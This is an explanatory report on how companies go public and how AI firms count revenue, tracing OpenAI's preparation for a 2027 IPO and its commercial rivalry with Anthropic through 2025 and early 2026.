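# OpenAI's readiness for an IPO in 2027 and its rivalry with Anthropic

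## How a company goes public and how AI companies count revenue

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expects to be ready in 2027 for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said this on 4 November 2026 at a *Wall Street Journal* technology conference in Napa, California. He added that business customers now bring in most of the company's revenue. OpenAI competes for those customers with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which went public later in November.

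How much Brockman promised in his answer depends on what a company has to do before an IPO. The remark about business customers is hard to assess without knowing how AI companies count revenue, because they use several methods that can give very different totals for the same business.

### From confidential draft to first trade

Under US law, a company can't offer or sell shares unless it registers the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, or qualifies for an exemption. Companies usually register an IPO on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances, management and risks, and how it plans to use the money it raises. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* points out that a company new to the market has no reporting history, so the prospectus is often investors' only source for this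 information.

Most companies now first submit their S-1 to the SEC as a confidential draft, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *IPO Guidebook* (2026). Companies of any size have been able to do this since July 2017, under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017). Before that, only "emerging growth companies" could, a class that today means companies with less than $1.235 billion in annual revenue. Confidential review lets a company drop its IPO plans without having shown its accounts to competitors. A company that goes ahead must publish the S-1 and all its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it begins the roadshow, the round of sales presentations to investors. The SEC kept that 15-day minimum when it widened confidential review in March 2025, according to the law firm Fried Frank (2025).

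SEC staff read the draft and send comments, and the company answers with a revised draft. The staff look for statements that conflict with SEC rules or accounting standards, and for explanations that are unclear or incomplete. They do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. Once the company has dealt with their comments, they declare the registration statement "effective", which permits the sale but does not endorse it or vouch for the accuracy of the prospectus. The SEC publishes the comment letters at least 20 business days after that, too late for anyone buying in the IPO. Readers can, however, compare the published drafts to see what the company changed.

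Gibson Dunn give these typical timings, with the warning that markets and regulators can upset them:

| Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|
| Kick-off meeting | 6–12 months of planning |
| Confidential submission | 4–6 weeks |
| First SEC comments | 4 weeks |
| Public S-1 | 4–10 weeks |
| Start of roadshow | 15 days |
| Pricing | 5–7 days |
| First trading day | 1 day |

The steps from confidential submission to first trade take roughly 11 to 17 weeks in total. OpenAI made its confidential submission in June 2026, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. At that pace, it could have listed by about October, so the length of the procedure does not explain the wait until 2027.

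During the roadshow, the underwriters, the investment banks that manage the sale, collect orders from large investors. Their order book records how many shares each investor wants and at what price. The company wants a high price to raise more money. The banks usually earn a percentage of the proceeds, so they want a high price too, but they also have to sell every share to clients who want a discount. The resulting price is a negotiated estimate, and the company makes the final decision on it.

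Trading begins the next day, and the market price can immediately move away from the offer price. WilmerHale's *2026 IPO Report* (2026) puts the median first-day gain at 5% for companies that listed in 2025 and 13% for those that listed from 2017 to 2021. Scarcity may explain part of any jump. Founders, employees and early investors have usually signed lock-up agreements that stop them selling, typically for 180 days, so generally only the shares sold in the IPO trade on the first day. The price can drop when the lock-ups end and many more shares reach the market.

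### What executives may say

A company preparing for an IPO has to be careful about its public statements, because the SEC and the courts read the word "offer" broadly enough to cover remarks that might merely stir public interest in the company or its shares. Making an offer too early or in the wrong form, known as "gun-jumping", can expose the company to civil liability and delay the IPO considerably.

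The company generally may not offer its shares until the S-1 is public. The main exception is "testing the waters", in which it gauges interest from large professional investors in private meetings. Submitting the S-1 confidentially does not loosen these limits, since that does not count as a public filing. Once the S-1 is public, the company may make spoken offers, according to *Communications During an IPO* by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Written offers must still be made through a prospectus with a price range or come with one, and the company generally has to file its media interviews with the SEC. It cannot sell any shares until the registration statement is effective.

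The company may continue to advertise, launch products and release factual information throughout, much as it did before. The law firm Gibson Dunn advises clients to avoid the financial press and not to discuss growth prospects, because an executive cannot control when a newspaper prints a remark or in what context.

Rule 135 lets a company announce a planned IPO, but only within narrow limits. The eCFR's *Notice of proposed registered offerings* allows a short notice with the company's name, the type and amount of the securities, their basic terms, the expected timing, and the manner and purpose of the offering. The notice must state that it is not an offer, and it may not name the underwriters. Anthropic used the rule to announce its confidential submission in a two-paragraph notice. It states that the filing gives the company "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review"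 and that Anthropic has set neither the number of shares nor the price. The notice omits revenue, losses and valuation because the rule does not allow them.

Another rule, 163A, protects statements a company makes more than 30 days before it files, if they do not refer to the offering, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. Brockman's answer did refer to an offering, so it appears to fall outside that protection. That alone does not make it an unlawful offer, but it gives a company's president good reason to answer such questions briefly.

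These limits may soon change. On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed changes to the rules for share offerings. *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*, by Juarez, Pinedo and colleagues, describes them as potentially the biggest reform of share offerings in over 20 years. A week later the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said he would also welcome reform of the gun-jumping rules, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes 'Gun-Jumping' Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). A company that lists in 2027 might therefore have more freedom to talk than Anthropic had.

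### Two meanings of "ready"

Accounts of the exchange in Napa differ slightly. Kitson reports that Brockman agreed OpenAI could go public in 2027. 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters report, says he was asked whether OpenAI could be ready for an IPO by then and answered "I think so". The difference matters because a company can finish preparing for an IPO and still find no buyers at the price it wants.

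To go public, a company of OpenAI's size needs three years of audited accounts, which for a listing in mid-2027 would normally mean 2024, 2025 and 2026. Preparing them is often what delays an IPO, according to Gibson Dunn. The company also needs internal financial controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of its books. Auditors do not have to give their own opinion on those controls until after the IPO, but the company must disclose any "material weakness" it knows of, which may put investors off. The SEC also has to finish its review. The board needs at least one independent director on its audit committee when the company lists and a majority of independent directors within a year, although a company with a controlling shareholder may delay some of these steps.

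A company can plan and staff most of this work. Gibson Dunn suggests starting a full year before the kick-off meeting, and later rehearsing for a few quarters by closing the books and reporting results as if the company were already public, and checking how long this takes.

Commercial readiness means that enough investors will pay the price the company wants. Management has much less control over this. Investors look for predictable results and a record of meeting forecasts, but their demand also depends on interest rates, rival share sales and sentiment about AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, 2026).

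Law firms recommend that a company finish the paperwork early and then wait for a good moment to list. Companies that rushed into the IPO boom of 2020 and 2021 before they were ready to operate as public companies soon lost investors' confidence, according to an accounting firm quoted by Gibson Dunn. Brockman's "I think so" is easiest to defend as a statement about procedure. If it is a forecast that OpenAI will list in 2027, it also depends on how investors judge the company's sales.

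### Run rate and recognized revenue

The public usually sees those sales as an annualized run rate, which is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to twelve months. A company that takes in $4.2 billion in a month has a run rate of 12 × $4.2 billion, or about $50 billion. OpenAI had reached roughly that figure at the end of November 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

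Recognized revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules. If a customer pays $1,200 in January for a year's subscription, the company recognizes $100 in each month of that year, even though all the cash arrives in January. Auditors check recognized revenue, which is included in the accounts in an S-1, but nobody has to check a run rate.

A growing company's annualized run rate can be much higher than its revenue for the past year. If a hypothetical company's monthly revenue rises by $0.2 billion each month, from $2.0 billion in January to $4.2 billion in December, its December run rate is $50.4 billion, but its revenue for the year is only $37.2 billion, about a quarter less. The company could be called a "$50 billion company" in a headline, but it has not yet earned that much in a year, and will do so over the next twelve months only if monthly revenue holds at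 December's level.

The run rate also depends on the period the company picks. In the same example, revenue in the last quarter is $12.0 billion, which gives a run rate of $48.0 billion when multiplied by four. Forlini notes that some companies extrapolate from a single day, which leaves even more room for choice. If business customers push daily revenue from $100 million at weekends to $150 million on weekdays, extrapolating from a Tuesday gives a run rate of about $54.8 billion, while extrapolating from a whole week gives $49.5 billion. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own figure.

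The one advantage of run rates is that they show a slowdown sooner than annual revenue does. If growth in the example stopped in December and revenue stayed at $4.2 billion a month, the run rate would stop rising at once. Recognized revenue for the following year would still be $50.4 billion, 35% more than the year before, even though monthly revenue had not grown since December. Investors need monthly or quarterly figures to see a slowdown early, and audited figures to know what a company has actually earned.

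### Gross and net revenue

Neither measure defines what counts as a sale when a customer buys through a partner. Many businesses buy AI models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep a share of the payment.

If a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud platform that keeps a hypothetical $20, a company that reports gross revenue books $100 of revenue and $20 of expense, while one that reports net revenue books $80 of revenue. Both have $80 left, but the first reports 25% more revenue. It also reports a lower profit margin. If running the model costs $40, both companies make $40, which is 40% of gross revenue and 50% of net revenue.

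Anthropic records the full amount that customers pay through partners such as Amazon's AWS and Google Cloud (the gross method), while OpenAI records only the share it keeps of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft (the net method), according to Sacra. Under US accounting rules, the method depends on whether the seller controls the service before it reaches the customer, so two companies with different contracts can properly use different methods. This makes Anthropic's headline revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's, by an amount that depends on how much of each company's sales goes through partners and what share the partners keep. Investors often price fast-growing companies at a multiple of revenue, so the choice of method can also affect valuations. If a partner keeps $20 of a $100 sale, then at ten times revenue the sale supports $1,000 of company value on the gross method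 and $800 on the net.

### Why business and consumer revenue behave differently

A consumer subscription is a fixed fee. Ten thousand people who pay $20 a month bring in $200,000 a month, however much they use the chatbot. Revenue changes only when people join, leave or switch plans, so it tends to be steady. The company pays for more computing power when subscribers use the chatbot heavily, and it also pays for the computing power used by people on a free version.

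Businesses often pay by usage instead. The AI company bills them for tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. When a customer sets AI agents to work on its software, its bill can multiply within weeks without a new contract. The bill can shrink just as fast, without a cancellation, if the customer moves some of its work to a cheaper model or to a competitor's. Fixed fees per employee and minimum annual spends bring in steadier revenue, so the mix of contracts matters as much as the total.

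The size of customers also affects how stable revenue is. Ten businesses that each spend $20,000 a month bring in $200,000, the same as 10,000 consumers who each pay $20. If one of the businesses halves its use, revenue falls by 5%. 500 subscribers would have to leave the consumer service to cause the same drop. This is one reason lawyers preparing an IPO look closely at how much revenue depends on a few large customers, and at the terms on which those customers can leave.

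Multiplying a month's revenue by twelve to get a run rate therefore assumes that subscribers stay and that metered customers keep using the service as heavily as they did that month. The second assumption is riskier when use has just doubled.

There is also no standard line between business and consumer revenue. A start-up that buys tokens from OpenAI to run a homework app for teenagers is a business customer based on who pays OpenAI, but part of the consumer market based on who uses the product. A freelance programmer with a personal subscription could count as either. Brockman's claim that businesses supply most of OpenAI's revenue could therefore be true under one definition and doubtful under another, especially if the majority is narrow.

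## To the end of 2025: two companies with different customers

Until the end of 2025, OpenAI relied mainly on ChatGPT subscriptions, while Anthropic sold access to its Claude models to businesses and software developers. InterCapital, an investment firm, estimates that businesses supply about 85% of Anthropic's revenue and calls this the inverse of OpenAI's mix. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts the share at roughly 80%. Both estimates date from 2026, so they are only a rough guide to 2025. InterCapital gives no figure for OpenAI, so its comparison supports little more than the claim that most of OpenAI's revenue came from consumers. Brockman said in November 2026 that most of it came from businesses, which would still be a large change.

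### How the two business models arose

OpenAI's first commercial product, released in 2020, was an API that let customers' software send text to a model and receive a reply for a fee. ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use in a browser, then changed the company's business. OpenAI released it for free in November 2022 and began selling a $20 monthly subscription the following February. The free version attracted a huge audience without a sales force, and some of those users subscribed.

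Consumers were still central to OpenAI's plans in autumn 2025. When Altman explained on a podcast why he expected steep growth, he began with ChatGPT and mentioned a future consumer device (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). He also hoped that OpenAI would become an important AI cloud provider and that AI would automate science.

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with other researchers and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company earned its first revenue in 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. It also offered a chatbot, but most of its sales came from businesses and developers, who could buy Claude directly or through a cloud platform. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, notes that cloud platforms let businesses buy Claude through suppliers they already use.

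Anthropic sold its models through more cloud platforms than OpenAI did. By February 2026 Claude was the only leading model on all three of the largest platforms, according to Anthropic (2026). OpenAI had promised Microsoft that its API would be exclusive to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and OpenAI (2025) confirmed in October that it would remain so. A company that bought its computing from Amazon could therefore add Claude to its existing account, but not OpenAI's API.

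### Revenue and losses in 2025

Anthropic's run rate rose from about $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion at the end of that year, by InterCapital's count. It had reached $4 billion by July 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic acquires Bun*, gives $5 billion for August and $7 billion for October, and Sacra estimates $9 billion for the end of the year.

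Anthropic's later filings make it possible to check those run rates. The company recognized $1.16 billion of revenue in the first half of 2025, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Of that, $787 million came in the second quarter, according to investor documents that Fortune (2026) describes. Sacra gives $2.545 billion for the first nine months and $4.585 billion for the full year. Subtraction yields the other quarters, and multiplying each quarter by four makes it comparable with a run rate:

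| Quarter of 2025 | Recognized revenue | Times four | Run rates given for the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.37 billion | $1.5 billion | $1 billion (January) |
| Second | $0.79 billion | $3.1 billion | none |
| Third | $1.39 billion | $5.5 billion | $4 billion (July), $5 billion (August) |
| Fourth | $2.04 billion | $8.2 billion | $7 billion (October), $9 billion (year-end) |

Anthropic's run rates for 2025 look credible, because they are about as consistent with its recognized revenue as they can be for a company growing this fast. The year-end run rate was still about twice the revenue recognized during the year, but that revenue was itself 12 times the 2024 total, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

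OpenAI's figures are harder to check because its S-1 is still confidential. In October 2025, people familiar with the company expected its run rate to reach about $20 billion by year-end, according to Reuters' *OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025). Press reports at the time gave its annual revenue as $13 billion. The investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman about that figure on the same podcast, and Altman replied, "We're doing well more revenue than that." Reports in early 2026 put full-year 2025 revenue at $13.1 billion. Altman's answer fits the run rate but not the year's total, and he did not say which he meant.

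On these numbers, OpenAI had almost three times Anthropic's revenue for 2025 but only a little over twice its run rate at the end of the year, because Anthropic was growing faster. OpenAI's real lead was somewhat larger, since Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners gross. Anthropic later overtook OpenAI, with a run rate that Sacra estimates at $80 billion by the end of October 2026, compared with the roughly $50 billion reported for OpenAI a month later.

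Both companies were losing large sums. Anthropic's operating expenses were $12.65 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' reading of the draft prospectus, cited in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). It spent $7.33 billion of that on computing and infrastructure, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Its operating loss grew from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025. Its net loss was $42 billion, but about $34 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of financing that could convert into shares.

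Microsoft has to include its share of OpenAI's losses in its own accounts. Ma reports that a $4 billion charge in Microsoft's results implied that OpenAI lost $12 billion in a single quarter. This matches Microsoft's stake of about a third at the time ($4 billion ÷ 0.325 ≈ $12.3 billion). Later reports put OpenAI's cash burn for all of 2025 at about $8 billion, so a large part of that quarter's loss was probably an accounting charge rather than cash spending.

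Anthropic's reliance on business customers also carried risk. Two customers, which Reuters does not name, supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, a little over $1 billion. The prospectus also warns that many of the largest customers have no long-term contracts and could reduce or stop their spending.

### Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's best-known business product, began as an experiment among the company's own engineers. It is a coding agent, a program that uses a Claude model to carry out a programming task rather than just suggest the next line. If a developer asks it to fix a bug, it reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program and its tests, and tries again if a test fails. The developer then reviews the changes. Anthropic launched a first version in February 2025 and made the product generally available in May. OpenAI released its own coding agent, Codex, that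 spring.

Coding suited this kind of product better than most office work. A program's files are text, which a language model can read and write, and automated tests let the agent find many of its own mistakes. Legal memos and marketing plans are harder to test this way. Programmers are also expensive, so an employer can spend a lot on an agent and still save money. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* attributes Claude Code's success in companies to its ability to reason through many steps at every stage of software development.

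Those steps also explain why coding brought in so much revenue. Suppose a model costs $3 per million tokens. A short question and its answer might use 2,000 tokens and cost less than a cent. An agent that rereads large parts of a program at each of a hundred steps might use 5 million tokens and cost $15. A programmer who hands over several such tasks a day can generate more revenue than a subscriber who pays $20 a month. But the customer's costs rise with that revenue, and Forrester notes that some organizations have already cut back because of the cost. Morningstar's analyst calls Anthropic's revenue repeatable "but not necessarily contractual".

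Anthropic announced in late 2025 that Claude Code had reached a run rate of $1 billion in November, six months after its general release, and named Netflix, Spotify and Salesforce among its users. In February 2026 the company put the run rate at more than $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of the year. Over the same weeks, business subscriptions had quadrupled, and business use had grown to more than half of Claude Code's revenue. The rest presumably came from individual developers, some of whom use it for their jobs.

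Claude Code was still a minority of Anthropic's sales, although Willison had suspected that it explained much of the company's growth. Its $1 billion run rate was 11% to 14% of the company's total, which was $7 billion in October and $9 billion in December. By February the total was $14 billion, and Claude Code's share had risen to about 18%. It had supplied at least a quarter of the growth since the new year. These figures probably understate how much Anthropic depended on programming, because they leave out companies that pay for Claude through the API to run their own coding tools.

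### OpenAI's recapitalization

Meanwhile, OpenAI was changing what its investors owned. It had started as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Investors in the subsidiary held claims on its profits up to a fixed cap instead of ordinary shares, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

On 28 October 2025 the company completed a recapitalization, which replaced those claims with ordinary stock. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the stakes at completion. The values in this table assume the company's valuation at the time, $500 billion:

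| Holder | Stake | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a warrant | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | about 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The warrant entitles the Foundation to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price is above that threshold, the larger the Foundation's additional stake. Public investors would have to allow for this possible dilution, but it would happen only if their own shares had done very well.

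The new stock removed a serious obstacle to an IPO. Public investors buy shares in fast-growing companies largely because the possible gains are unlimited, so a capped claim would have been hard to price and even harder to sell. All of OpenAI's shareholders now hold the same type of stock and gain in proportion to their stakes. Fortune (2025) reports that the deal also lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that SoftBank's approval of a $22.5 billion investment depended on the restructuring.

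OpenAI needed other parties to agree. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the announcement by its board chair, describes nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which led to several changes, including safety conditions. The Foundation kept control of the company and appoints its directors, whereas at Anthropic, trustees without a financial stake can elect most of the board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

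Microsoft also supported the recapitalization and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, so OpenAI could buy more freely elsewhere. In return, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, about 19 times its 2025 revenue. Microsoft keeps its share of OpenAI's revenue until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and its rights to use OpenAI's models and products now run through 2032. The recapitalization made a listing possible but left OpenAI with large obligations to Microsoft, its biggest outside shareholder.

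### The first reports of an IPO

On the day the recapitalization closed, Altman said in a livestream that an IPO was "the most likely path for us, given the capital needs that we'll have". Later that week Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing for an IPO at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, twice its value at the time and about 50 times its expected year-end run rate. Reuters' sources said OpenAI might file in the second half of 2026 and had discussed raising at least $60 billion.

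Friar, the finance chief, had told associates that OpenAI was aiming to list in 2027, while some advisers expected a listing in late 2026. Anthropic went public then instead of OpenAI. The filing came in June 2026, slightly earlier than Reuters' sources expected. OpenAI is still aiming for 2027, and Brockman in effect repeated that target a year after Friar.

OpenAI had announced about $1.4 trillion of financial commitments, and $60 billion would cover roughly 4% of them. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, expected the company to need hundreds of billions of dollars within a few years, much of it as debt, according to Axios' *OpenAI's future IPO frenzy* (2025). By February 2026 OpenAI had reportedly cut its spending plans to around $600 billion by 2030, which reduced its need for capital but did not eliminate it.

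Altman responded to doubts about the commitments by saying that revenue would grow enough to meet them. OpenAI had earlier predicted $100 billion of annual revenue by 2029. When Gerstner suggested it would reach that figure in 2028 or 2029, Altman replied, "How about '27?" OpenAI's reported run rate in late November 2026 was roughly $50 billion, so it would have to double its sales to reach $100 billion. Reports of stalled growth make that look much less likely than it did when he spoke.

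In public, the company played down the IPO. A spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI "could not possibly have set a date". On 5 November 2025 Friar said at a *Wall Street Journal* conference that an IPO was "not on the cards right now" (NDTV, *IPO Not On The Cards*). She added that the restructuring did not signal an imminent listing and that growth and research came before profit (Lamba, 2025, *OpenAI is not working on an IPO yet, CFO says*). This does not necessarily contradict what she had told associates, because a company that hopes to list in 2027 can truthfully deny in 2025 that an IPO is near, even if it has begun to prepare.

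In December, Altman said on the *Big Technology Podcast* that he was "0%" excited to run a public company and that being public might be "really annoying" for OpenAI in some ways, according to Fortune (2025). He said he did not know whether the company would list in 2026, but he acknowledged that it needed a lot of capital and would eventually reach the legal limits on the number of shareholders in a private company.

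## January to May 2026: OpenAI turns to business customers

At the start of 2026, OpenAI's business still depended mainly on consumers. In late January, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was aiming for an IPO in the fourth quarter and had begun informal talks with banks. *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance* (Nolan, 2026) described a race to go public before Anthropic. OODAloop's *OpenAI Plans Fourth-Quarter IPO in Race to Beat Anthropic to Market* reported that OpenAI had hired Ajmere Dale as chief accounting officer and Cynthia Gaylor as a finance officer to oversee investor relations.

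The fourth-quarter target was tentative. The report surprised some OpenAI executives, according to a *New York Times* headline reproduced in Ben's Bites' *Sources*, and Friar had been telling associates to expect a listing in 2027. CNBC repeated the target on 17 March but added that the timing could change. Since a company typically needs 11 to 17 weeks between its confidential submission and its first trade, OpenAI could have submitted its draft as late as early September and still listed in 2026.

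### The end of the "side quests"

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff in the second week of March that the company would pause its side projects and concentrate on programming tools and products for businesses. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, according to the *Journal*, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications*. The *Journal* attributed the change partly to Anthropic, which had become the usual choice for businesses thanks to Claude Code and Cowork, its agent for office work.

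Simo also wanted to turn ChatGPT into "a productivity tool" and its users into "high-compute users". More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, but only about 50 million paid. Heavier use under a flat subscription raises OpenAI's costs but not its revenue, so the plan makes commercial sense if heavy users move to more expensive plans or their employers start paying for what they use.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) listed OpenAI's side projects as two app platforms, a browser, a social video app, a device with the designer Jony Ive, medical research and advertising. He doubted that dropping them would solve OpenAI's problem, because OpenAI had started them to find a more durable advantage than a model that competitors can match. Coding and office software did not obviously provide such an advantage either.

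OpenAI acted on the new strategy quickly. Late in March it cancelled Sora, its video generator (Heath, 2026). It was moving resources to Codex, its coding agent, because it had concluded that such agents were becoming useful for much more than coding. It planned to combine Codex, ChatGPT and web browsing in a single "superapp".

The focus was not complete, however. On 2 April Simo announced that OpenAI was buying TBPN, a talk show. The next day she told staff in a memo that she was taking medical leave, weeks after setting the new strategy. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reports that in the same memo she moved another executive to work on complex deals, including a venture, reportedly valued at $10 billion before new investment, to distribute OpenAI's technology. AI companies often make such deals with private equity firms, hoping that the businesses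 those firms own will come to depend on their models.

### The $122 billion round

On 31 March OpenAI closed by far its largest funding round. Investors committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Without it, the company was valued at $730 billion, 46% more than at the recapitalization five months earlier. Amazon committed $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank committed $30 billion each, together 90% of the total. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing to OpenAI, so some of their money will come back to them as revenue.

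Amazon will pay $35 billion of its share of OpenAI's $122 billion round only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). A listing would therefore bring in $35 billion on top of the proceeds from the IPO, in which OpenAI had discussed raising at least $60 billion. This gives OpenAI a strong reason not to delay a listing for long, unless it expects to reach the milestone first.

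The round also included more than $3 billion from individuals, whom OpenAI reached through banks for the first time. They were clients of three "very large banks", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026). The investment firm ARK was also to add OpenAI shares to several of its exchange-traded funds, which anyone with a brokerage account can buy. Friar connected this to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity and said people should have access to "the economic upside" as well as the technology.

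On 8 April she went further and told CNBC that OpenAI would reserve part of its IPO for individual investors. She cited "really strong demand" from individuals in the funding round, according to Reuters' *OpenAI will reserve portion of IPO shares for retail investors* (2026). Individuals supplied only about 2.5% of that round, but selling to them as well as to large funds would help a company that hoped for a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

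### The forecast of parity

When it announced the round, OpenAI (2026) said it was earning $2 billion a month in revenue, more than 40% of it from enterprise customers. Denise Dresser, who had become chief revenue officer about three months earlier, repeated the enterprise share on 8 April in *The next phase of enterprise AI* and wrote that enterprise revenue was "on track to reach parity with consumer by the end of 2026" (Dresser, 2026).

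These figures imply enterprise revenue of a little over $0.8 billion a month and consumer revenue of just under $1.2 billion. The split is plausible, since OpenAI's 50 million subscribers would bring in $1 billion a month if they paid an average of $20 each.

To reach parity with consumer revenue, enterprise revenue would have to grow by 50% if consumer revenue stayed flat, and by 125% if consumer revenue also grew by 50%. Weak subscription sales would therefore bring parity closer. Brockman's remark in November that businesses supplied most of OpenAI's revenue implies that the company beat Dresser's forecast by almost two months, but this alone does not show that the enterprise business had done well.

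Neither announcement defined "enterprise". Dresser's examples of customers included Goldman Sachs, the insurer State Farm and Cursor, which makes a code editor that programmers can buy for themselves. She therefore seems to have counted software companies that build OpenAI's models into their own products, regardless of who uses those products. She also reported that Codex had reached 3 million weekly users, up from the "over 2 million" OpenAI had reported eight days earlier. This figure does not show how many of them pay.

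The enterprise share hardly seems to have moved during the spring. *OpenAI Enterprise Revenue Soaring to $20 Billion or More This Year* (Bob Evans, 2026) reports that at an online event in early June, Dresser was still putting it at 40% and predicting 50% by the end of the year. The phrase "more than 40%" allows for some growth during that time.

Total revenue also had to rise sharply for OpenAI to reach its goal of tripling the 2025 figure of about $13 billion to roughly $39 billion in 2026. At $2 billion a month, it would have earned at most about $6 billion by the end of March, so it needed to average about $3.7 billion a month for the rest of the year. In late April a press report alleged that OpenAI had missed internal targets for revenue and user growth. Altman and Friar called the report "ridiculous" in a joint statement to CNBC. The part that Octagon AI quotes is about their agreement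 on buying computing power and gives no sales figures.

### Anthropic's run rate and its $65 billion round

Anthropic was growing much faster than OpenAI. Its revenue run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion on 12 February and $30 billion on 6 April, according to company announcements that Willison (2026) collected. It passed $47 billion in May. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) reports that the number of Anthropic customers spending more than $1 million a year rose from 500 in February to over 1,000 in early April.

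Recognized revenue supports these run rates. Anthropic's first-quarter revenue was $4.8 billion, or $19.2 billion annualized. That lies between the run rates for the start and end of the quarter and is close to the $19 billion reported for March. Its prospectus later showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, which leaves $11.5 billion for the second quarter, or $46 billion annualized.

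On 28 May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and so became more valuable than OpenAI. The total included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon, according to Anthropic. The new commitments therefore came to $50 billion. The two rounds compare as follows:

| | OpenAI, 31 March | Anthropic, 28 May |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | $122 billion | $65 billion |
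| Valuation, including new money | $852 billion | $965 billion |
| Run rate at the time | $24 billion | $47 billion |
| Valuation divided by run rate | 36 | 21 |

Investors paid much less for each dollar of Anthropic's run rate, even though it was growing faster. Anthropic's practice of counting cloud sales gross explains little of the difference. If its run rate were 10% lower, its ratio of valuation to run rate would rise only from 21 to 23. Investors may have doubted that customers who pay by usage would keep spending at May's level, or they may have highly valued ChatGPT's audience. A dozen investment firms, including Altimeter, Sequoia and Fidelity, took part in both rounds, so the difference in price does not simply reflect different groups of investors.

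### The dispute over cloud sales

By April the two companies were close enough in size for accounting methods to affect which one looked larger. Both calculate run rates by multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13, except for Anthropic's subscriptions, where it multiplies monthly revenue by 12, according to a March report by The Information that The Decoder summarizes. The important difference is that Anthropic counts the full value of its sales through cloud providers, while OpenAI counts only the 20% it receives from Microsoft for sales through Azure.

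In a 12 April staff memo that soon leaked, Dresser called Anthropic's run rate "inflated" and put the excess at about $8 billion. She objected that Anthropic was "grossing up" its revenue-sharing deals with Amazon and Google. She wrote that OpenAI's net method was closer to the standards it would have to meet as a public company.

Dresser also told staff in the memo that the partnership with Microsoft had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", because many of them bought their AI through Amazon. OpenAI had recently started selling there, and she called the demand "frankly staggering", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Amazon was also one of the sales channels whose accounting she criticized.

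Anthropic did not immediately comment to Axios on the memo. It regards itself as the "principal" in these sales, the party responsible for providing the service, and Amazon and Google as only distributors, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, treats Microsoft as the principal in sales through Azure. Accounting rules allow both positions, and Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that even two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. Dresser was therefore wrong if she meant that a public company must report such sales net.

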